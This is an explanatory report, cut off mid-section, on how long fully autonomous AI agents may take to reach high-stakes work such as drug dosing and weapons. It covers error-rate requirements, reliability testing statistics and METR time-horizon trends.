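# When fully autonomous AI agents will reach high-stakes work, compared with lower-consequence work

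## What is a fully autonomous high-stakes agent, and why might it arrive later?

A fully autonomous high-stakes agent is an AI system that works without anyone approving its actions or standing ready to stop them, in a job where a single error can cause death, serious injury or a comparable irreversible loss. Examples would include a program that sets and delivers drug doses without a pharmacist's check and an AI-guided drone that picks its own targets. Many forecasters expect AI systems to work alone on ordinary office and customer-service tasks years before anyone trusts them alone with tasks like these. The usual explanation is that dangerous work leaves almost no room for error, and reducing errors takes time.

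### What counts as an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps, rather than only answering prompts. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for software teams, excludes simple chatbots from its definition because their language models do not control how the work proceeds.

When a customer tells a shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy, sends the money and emails the customer. After each step, the model reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes the job or hands the case to a person. A chatbot that only explained the returns policy could mislead the customer but could not issue a refund.

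Some people use "agent" in a stricter sense. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, means something close to an employee or intern whom a company would hire. The refund program hardly counts as an agent in that sense, so two people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether agents have arrived.

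### Who can stop it

The shop's owner can require an employee to approve each refund the agent prepares before any money moves. The closest equivalent among weapons is what *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a U.S. Department of Defense directive, calls a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon may then track them, time the shot and guide itself to them.

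Or the owner can let the agent pay refunds as it goes while an employee watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls a weapon run this way "operator-supervised", meaning the operator can break off an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In much of the academic literature, a human is "in the loop" if they must approve and "on the loop" if they supervise. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches those phrases to the two Pentagon categories.

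A fully autonomous refund agent pays refunds without human involvement, and staff see only the monthly total. A fully autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself after its operator launches it.

Full autonomy means that the agent acts without a person approving each action or watching in time to stop it. An employee who reads the refund log on Fridays is not supervising Tuesday's payments, because it is too late to stop them. A weapon operator with half a second to press a stop button is in much the same position. Approval can also become a formality. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

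A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon includes supervised weapons in this class because they don't need a person to approve each shot. No US policy requires a human in the loop, the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), although officials and commentators often cite one. The definition may also change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on these weapons within 90 days, and *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes covering the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones themselves.

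A fully autonomous weapon need not be an AI agent. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), air-defence systems can qualify, and they generally run on simple fixed rules. An old missile-defence gun is therefore not proof that AI is ready for lethal work. Conversely, an AI program that recommends targets to a human decision-maker is not an autonomous weapon.

### Autonomy as a choice, and its limits

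An agent's capability is separate from how much freedom people give it. Feng and his co-authors define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without its user's involvement. By this definition, a crude agent that runs unwatched in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every step. Their scale has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines.

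The arrival of full autonomy depends partly on when people decide to allow it, which may be years after a machine is technically capable of it. Just Security reports that the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most AI agents are still not fully autonomous.

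People also grant bounded autonomy, which is full autonomy within limits they set beforehand on place, time, task or target type. The shop might let its agent pay refunds of up to $50 alone and send anything larger to a manager. OpenAI recommends this approach, with human oversight of large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Militaries set similar limits. According to the ICRC (2026), existing autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under supervision. The U.S. Department of Defense requires its weapons to finish an attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator.

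*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) places full autonomy "in some conditions" and full autonomy "in all conditions" two levels apart on the scale. A forecast date for "autonomous weapons" or "autonomous doctors" means little unless the forecaster states which conditions it covers.

### What makes the stakes high

The stakes of a task depend on how severe the harm from an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and how many people it could affect. No single factor is enough to determine the stakes. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a paper from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible. A mistaken refund for a kettle would therefore count as irreversible, even though the shop would lose only the price of the kettle.

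Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the law's list of high-risk AI. One factor in that decision is how easily people can correct a bad outcome. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct.

A hospital could use one agent to book appointments, a lower-stakes task, and another to set drug doses, a high-stakes one. If the booking agent schedules a patient for the wrong day, the patient can call and a clerk can move the appointment. If the dosing agent sets a heart drug at ten times the right dose, the patient may die before anyone reads the chart. Smaller dosing errors may go unnoticed, because when a patient on a slightly excessive dose gets sicker, the staff may blame the disease. And if the error comes from a rule the agent applies to every patient, it affects the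 whole ward.

The dosing program is a high-stakes agent because a single error can cause death, serious injury or comparable irreversible loss. The booking program is a lower-consequence agent because its errors are usually minor, noticed and reversible. It can still make a high-stakes error, such as losing an urgent cancer referral, so a careful hospital would put urgent referrals outside its bounds.

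Like medicine, programming includes both low-stakes and high-stakes work. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that mistakes are tolerable in casual coding, but that a flaw in serious production software can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. It therefore makes more sense to forecast autonomy for individual tasks than for whole fields such as medicine or software.

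### Counting in nines

Engineers often describe very low failure rates in "nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in failures.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 1 |

An agent that fails a fraction *f* of the time has −log₁₀ *f* nines, so a 95% success rate is about 1.3 nines. Percentages make important differences look small here. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% removes nine out of every ten failures, just as going from 90% to 99% does.

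An agent's reliability also depends on whether the percentage counts single actions or whole tasks. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, completes a ten-action task only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), so two nines of reliability per action become about one nine per task.

Not every failure is harmful. A dosing agent that refers one case in twenty to a pharmacist leaves 5% of its work unfinished, but may never hurt anyone. Jobs should therefore be compared by their error requirement, the highest rate of *harmful* errors at which people would accept an agent for the job.

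Reliability includes how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, as well as how often it is right on average. Suppose two agents that set drug doses are each right 99% of the time, but one fails at random and the other fails on nearly every patient with damaged kidneys. Once the hospital knows the second agent's pattern, it can keep those patients away from that agent. It can't do the same with the first agent because it can't predict which patients will get the wrong dose.

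### Four dates that forecasts confuse

"When will it arrive?" has at least four answers.

- **First demonstration:** the agent does the task once, or for an audience.
- **First real use:** it does the task where the consequences are real.
- **Licensed routine use:** whoever is responsible for the work has approved the agent as a normal way of doing it.
- **Wide use:** it does a large share of all such work.

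Driverless cars show how many years can separate a first demonstration from widespread use. Karpathy pointed to a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, he had a flawless ride around Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project. When he spoke to Patel in 2025, cars with nobody at the wheel were carrying passengers, but he still said self-driving was not close to finished, because he meant self-driving at scale, when people no longer need a driving licence. People who disagree about when driverless cars arrived may agree on the facts but have different milestones in mind.

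The order of approval and first use can also vary. The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior approval of many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which means making a weapon available for operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Approval therefore comes before first real use. But officials can request a waiver in cases of urgent military need, and the weapon may then be used in combat without that review. By contrast, a shop's management can decide to use a refund agent without a regulator's licence.

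The lag is the time between lower-consequence agents reaching routine unsupervised use and high-stakes agents reaching it. The comparison has to use the same milestone for both. Comparing the first demonstration of a refund agent with the wide use of robot surgeons would give an enormous lag, most of it due to the difference in milestones.

### The argument for a delay

Karpathy's version of the argument is that the gap between a demonstration and a product is very large where "the cost of failure is too high". He calls the work in between a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time is only the first nine and every further nine takes the same amount of work again. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

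1. High-stakes work has a far stricter error requirement than lower-consequence work.
2. Agents' rate of harmful errors falls gradually, so each further nine takes considerable time.
3. At any given date, agents are about as error-prone in high-stakes work as in lower-consequence work.
4. People grant an agent full autonomy when it meets the error requirement for the job, and not before.

High-stakes agents therefore reach full autonomy later. If lower-consequence work needs *a* nines of reliability, high-stakes work needs *b*, and each nine takes *t* years, the lag is (*b* − *a*) × *t*. Suppose refunds need two nines (99%) and drug dosing needs five (99.999%). The lag is three years if each nine takes a year but nine months if each takes three months, so a very strict requirement does not by itself mean a long wait.

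Premise 1 is plausible. If an agent is 99.9% reliable, a shop that uses it to handle 1,000 refunds a day will get about one wrong each day and hardly notice. At the same error rate, a hospital that gives 1,000 doses a day will give about one wrong dose each day. Even if only one wrong dose in a hundred did serious harm, the hospital would seriously injure three or four patients a year. But the premise doesn't specify how many errors each job can tolerate, or how anyone could show that an agent stays within that limit.

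The strength of premise 2 depends on how many years it takes to add each nine of reliability. The evidence includes the growth of agents' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete at a stated success rate) and the reliability of today's agents, including those that already work alone. The premise would weaken if engineers could build a reliable system from an unreliable model by adding checks and backups, because they might then gain several nines at once.

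Premise 3 is doubtful wherever the dangerous task is narrow. A machine that only has to recognise an incoming missile may be several nines more reliable than an agent that has to understand a customer's complaint, and that head start shortens the lag accordingly. General-purpose models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which companies train for many tasks, don't have this advantage, so whether anyone can trust them with lethal decisions is a separate question.

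Premise 4 may be the weakest of the four. Liability, cost or politics could delay the use of an agent that is good enough, and a war could lead people to use one before it is ready. The histories of driverless cars, medical AI and automatic flight show how long acceptance took and what it depended on. Weapons that choose their own targets complicate the argument because armed forces already use them. Even if high-stakes agents do arrive later, the error requirement may not be the cause, and a forecaster who has the cause wrong can misjudge the date despite being right about the past.

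## How few errors must a high-stakes agent make, and how can that be shown?

An owner who pays for checks on an agent's work has a financial reason to stop checking once the agent's errors would cost less than the checks. That break-even point gives a rough maximum error rate for each job.

Suppose that an agent makes a harmful error in a fraction *p* of its cases, and that each error costs *L*. A person can check a case at a cost of *c* and catches a share *r* of the errors. Without checks, errors cost the owner *pL* per case on average. With checks, the owner pays *c* on every case and still bears the errors that the checker misses, for a total of *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Leaving the agent alone is cheaper when

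*pL* < *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, which simplifies to *p* < *c*/(*rL*).

The quantity *c*/(*rL*) is the break-even error rate.

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches every error (*r* = 1). If a mistaken refund costs the shop $50, the break-even error rate is 5/50, or 10%, so the shop would save money by not checking an agent that gets one refund in twelve wrong. If a fatal dosing error costs $5 million, the break-even rate is 5/5,000,000, or one in a million, which is 100,000 times lower than the rate for refunds.

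Expensive checks narrow that gap. If only a specialist can review the dose, at $500 a case, the break-even rate for dosing rises to one in 10,000. If waiting for a person is dangerous, as when a missile is seconds from a ship, *c* also includes the harm of the delay, so the break-even rate can be quite high even though the work is lethal.

A careless checker also raises the break-even rate. If a pharmacist approves nearly everything and catches only one error in ten, the rate for the $5 check rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The agent is no safer, but dropping the check does little harm because it was catching so few errors.

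### What the break-even rate leaves out

At one fatal error per million doses, a hospital would spend $5 million on checks for each death prevented. Dropping the checks at that point means valuing a patient's life at $5 million. Many people would want a higher figure, and some would refuse to name one.

The owner may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose a death costs the family and everyone else $5 million in all, but a court would make the hospital pay only $500,000. The hospital's break-even rate is then one in 100,000, ten times the rate for society. This is one reason for a regulator, rather than the buyer, to set the limit.

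Copies of an agent can also fail together. If a thousand hospitals run the same program and one of its rules is wrong for patients with damaged kidneys, all the hospitals can make the same mistake on the same day. The average loss per dose may be no greater than if the errors were scattered over years, so the formula gives the same answer in both cases. But when errors are scattered, staff have a chance to investigate the first death and switch the agent off before the second.

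### Limits in aviation and industry

Some industries have written their error requirements down. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for companies that want approval for large aircraft. Its limits tighten as the consequences get worse:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
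| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The last line applies to each separate way in which the aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, though people often quote it as a limit for the whole aircraft. The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, so they limited all such failures together to one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of that limit.

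Besides meeting the numerical target, a system must satisfy the FAA's rule that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. Under that rule, a lone AI model that could bring down an airliner with one wrong output would probably be unacceptable at any measured error rate.

Factories and power stations use an international standard, IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each level has two limits. One counts dangerous failures per demand, meaning per occasion when the system has to act, and suits equipment that rarely has to do anything. The other counts failures per hour and suits equipment that works all the time. A summary by the instrument maker PR electronics gives these ceilings:

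| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The columns are easy to mix up. At the SIL 4 limit per demand, an emergency valve that has to close once a year would fail about once in 10,000 years. That is close to the hourly limit, since 100 million hours is about 11,400 years. But a dosing agent that sets 1,000 doses a day would fail every ten days at the same per-demand limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents these standards as models for AI agents, but gives the SIL 4 limit as below one in 100,000, with no unit. That figure is the bottom of the per-demand range for SIL 4, and the upper limit is one in 10,000.

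### "No worse than a person"

The law sets no comparable ceiling for driving, so people usually judge driverless cars against human drivers. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts deaths at 36,640 for the year, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.6 million hours of driving. This rate is less than three times the aviation ceiling of one in 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together, though a crashed airliner kills far more people than a crashed car.

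A benchmark based on human performance changes over time. According to Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, the US road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. It rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again. In the first half of 2026 it was 1.02, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. A self-driving car that only just matched the human rate in 2021 would therefore have fallen short of it in 2026, even if the car's own safety had not changed.

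The standard also depends on which drivers the car has to match. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 there were 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico. An AI driver that exactly matched the national average would kill people in Massachusetts at nearly twice the rate of the drivers it replaced. Matching a sober, rested driver would be harder than matching the average, which includes drunk drivers. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite.

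An absolute limit avoids these arguments. In some fields it may be the only workable kind, because the FAA, for example, does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crews' errors, so it could hardly require an autopilot to make fewer. But an absolute limit can exclude an agent that would save lives. Suppose hospital staff make one fatal dosing error in 100,000 doses, and an agent makes one in 300,000. Under a limit of one in a million, the hospital would have to reject the agent and keep relying on staff, who make three times as many fatal errors.

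So the claim that high-stakes work has a far stricter error requirement is true of aircraft systems, where the limit is absolute and very low. The claim is weaker for jobs that people do badly, if the agent only has to do no worse than they do.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A limit is of little use unless someone can tell whether an agent meets it. Suppose an agent has handled *n* cases without a harmful error. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. With any higher rate, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

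*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A perfect score on a test of 300 tasks therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets this out for each of the SIL limits. If the agent makes one error in *n* cases, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the test can continue but needs more cases to show the same error rate.

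The refund agent needs 30 error-free cases to show that its error rate is below the 10% break-even rate, and a busy shop can collect those in an hour. The dosing agent needs three million error-free cases, which would take a hospital that gives 1,000 doses a day just over eight years to collect. A hundred such hospitals pooling their records would take a month.

With a perfect checker, the test always costs three times as much as one error, because it needs 3/*p* cases and the break-even rate *p* is *c*/*L*. If a pharmacist checks all three million doses at $5 each, the bill is $15 million, three times the cost of one fatal error. The shop's 30 checks cost $150, again three times the cost of one error. A large hospital chain could pay the $15 million, but a single hospital could not easily find enough patients for the test.

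The amount of testing needed depends heavily on whether the limit counts failures per demand or per hour. For SIL 4 per demand, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough. SIL 4 per hour requires 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars, using the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

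That is the easiest version of the question because it assumes that no one dies. If the cars do sometimes kill people, measuring their death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving and 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles and about 500 years. A smaller safety advantage takes more miles to prove, and if the cars are only 5% safer, the test takes 215 billion miles.

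Less serious harm is much easier to measure because it is more common. To show that they match the human rate of reported injuries, the same hundred cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. For reported crashes, they would need 1.6 million miles without one, which would take one month.

The test takes centuries in these results because the assumed fleet is small. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks and 11 billion in about five years. But a fleet that size is already a public service, and Kalra and Paddock argued that no one could finish the test *before* putting the cars on sale. Their arithmetic remains sounder than its use as a safety test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2025) regretted that Kalra and Paddock had not cited earlier work from aerospace.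 Ladkin also quoted the autonomous-vehicle specialist Phil Koopman, who called the paper dated and saw several reasons to doubt that passing such a test shows a car is acceptably safe.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years to see one failure.

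Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to reach the target by fixing bugs as they appear. They extrapolated from a real experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, because testing reveals a bug only when it causes a failure, and that bug would almost never cause one.

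Another hope is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But programmers often make mistakes on the same hard cases. If two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it. Voting may well make the system safer, but engineers cannot measure the improvement by testing.

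Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept limits loose enough to measure or give up on proving reliability by experiment. Aircraft makers do something close to the second. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and lets manufacturers rely instead on a disciplined development process in which they write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and verify the design against it. Decades of safe service give some assurance that this method works. No one can yet inspect a large neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training rather than from written requirements.

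Not every dangerous job needs error rates as low as aviation's, though. Ashmore (2014), a researcher at Britain's defence laboratory, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that doing so is practical in all cases. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Most software tests can't support a claim as strict as one fatal error in a million doses, but a large group of hospitals could gather enough evidence for one. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take a hundred hospitals about 82 years at 1,000 doses a day each.

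### Why an update restarts the count

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the last *n*, and that the same program handles it. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the future mix of inputs must be identical to the past mix, not merely similar. The chance of failure must also stay constant, the program must carry nothing over from one case to the next, and someone must have detected every failure.

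Their example of a near-identical mix is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its critical job. If earlier users never entered that combination, their records will show no failures. A new customer whose data occasionally contain it will see failures that could not have been predicted from those records.

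AI agents make each of these conditions hard to meet. An agent that keeps notes on past patients carries information from one case to the next. A slight overdose that no one notices is logged as a success. A new version of the model is a different program. It may make fewer errors overall but still make them on patients whom the old version handled well, so the old version's clean record cannot be counted in its favour.

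Suppose the supplier of the dosing agent replaces the model every six months. At 1,000 doses a day, a hospital collects about 180,000 doses on each version. Even a perfect record then shows only that the error rate is below about one in 60,000. The hospital can keep the old version for longer, but then it goes without the improvements. It can also pool its records with other hospitals. About seventeen hospitals of the same size, all running the same version, would reach three million doses before the next update.

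Aircraft makers can reuse their existing safety analysis when they change a design. The FAA asks for at least an assessment of how the change affects that analysis, and the result can be a short statement that it still holds. This is reasonable when engineers can show that a new brake controller does not affect other systems. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on almost any input. A supplier who retrains a model to fix children's doses has no comparable way to show that adults' doses are unaffected, so the supplier has to test them again.

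### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can supply some of that testing quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which handles one input a month, and processes it in a tenth of a second, could reach their one-in-a-billion target in 16 days of continuous testing. Simulation could also speed up the testing of an agent that makes rare but grave decisions, but someone has to know the right answer to every simulated case. Butler and Finelli warned that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

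The cases also have to be realistic. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured safety assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. The developer would have had no reason to include GPS in a simulator, so the program could have passed a billion simulated trials. Simulation is good for finding faults and rejecting a bad update within hours, but a clean result bounds the error rate only under the simulated conditions.

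Near misses are far more common than deaths. Among human drivers there are about 174 reported crashes for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, a developer could estimate their death rate from the minor crashes in a few million miles of driving. But a driverless car may have few minor crashes and still, on rare occasions, fail to recognise a pedestrian. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. A comparison that Kalra and Paddock cite found that they might have fewer property-damage crashes than human drivers, but it did not support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

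The dosing agent has the same difficulty. If at most one wrong dose in a hundred is fatal, then showing that fewer than one dose in 10,000 is wrong is enough to show that fewer than one in a million is fatal. That takes 30,000 doses without an error, which one hospital would give in a month, instead of eight years of doses. But the result depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure. If that figure comes from records of human mistakes, it may not fit an agent that seldom errs but confuses milligrams with micrograms when it does, because more of its mistakes could be fatal.

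Near misses can still show early that an agent is too dangerous, and a pharmacist who checks every dose during a trial period catches and records these errors before they reach a patient. Because some uncertainty will remain, Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, with regulators revising the rules as results come in. A pilot exposes some people to a machine that no one has proved safe, and Kalra and Paddock propose that developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability.

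## How many years does each further nine of reliability take?

By the break-even figures, a refund agent can get one case in ten wrong and a dosing agent only one in a million, a difference of five nines. How long it takes to close that gap depends on how fast agents' error rates fall, and no one has a long record of those rates even at one in a thousand. The best long record of agents' progress measures the length of task they can finish.

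METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps that record. Thomas Kwa and colleagues there introduced the measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Converting it into nines requires some mathematics and one large assumption, and the estimates range from about one year per nine to more than three years.

### Timing tasks on people

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled contractors with about five years' experience as they attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. If METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate. Each agent tries every task several times, and METR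 marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Agents pass short tasks more often than long ones. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near 100% on the shortest tasks to near zero on the longest:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 80%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

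The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but it varies from task to task. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

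### How fast the horizons grow

The original paper found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228. It estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

Some of that speed-up comes from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepens the trend even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks are better but concludes that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

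By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon, at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly every task in the set, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

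In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks than before. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

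None of these figures is for a success rate above 80%. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a 99% success rate takes 300 passes without a failure, and METR's January set has only 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Faulty tasks also lower scores. If a scoring mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, a perfect agent will score 99%.

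METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the two horizons it can measure have moved together. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. All the estimates of years per nine below rely on this expectation.

### Ord's half-life

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to any other. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has already got. (The minutes are those a person would need, not the agent's own.) In other words, its hazard rate is constant. If the hazard rate is *r*, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* without failing is

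*S*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*).

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, and the 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, corresponds to their half-life. Since *S*(*T*₅₀) = ½, the hazard rate is *r* = ln 2/*T*₅₀. Setting *S*(*t*) equal to any other success rate *p* then gives the horizon at that rate:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*p*)/ln 2.

The 80% horizon works out to about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon to 1/7, the 99% horizon to 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon to 1/693. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would complete ten-minute tasks 99% of the time and one-minute tasks 99.9% of the time.

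The hazard rate would be constant if a long task were a chain of short ones and failing any of them ruined the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A constant hazard rate would also mean that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and METR measured 0.25.

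To turn this into years, suppose that every horizon doubles in the same time *D*. The 99% horizon today is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so it has to grow 69-fold to reach the length that the 50% horizon has already reached. That takes log₂ 69, or 6.1, doublings. In general,

lag = *D* × log₂(*T*₅₀/*T*ₚ).

If agents' time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, doubles every seven months, they reach 99% success on tasks of a given length 3.6 years after they reach 50%, and the lag for 99.9% is 5.5 years. If it doubles every 4.3 months, the lags are 2.2 and 3.4 years. Each further nine makes the horizon ten times shorter, which adds 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace and 14 at the faster.

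The formula does not depend on the length of the 50% horizon, which helps because the horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The lag also depends on the shape of the curve between 50% and 99%, which is much harder to estimate.

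### Hamilton's correction

Nine months later Ord gave up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credited Gus Hamilton, who had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. Engineers and medical statisticians use this curve for risks that change over time:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

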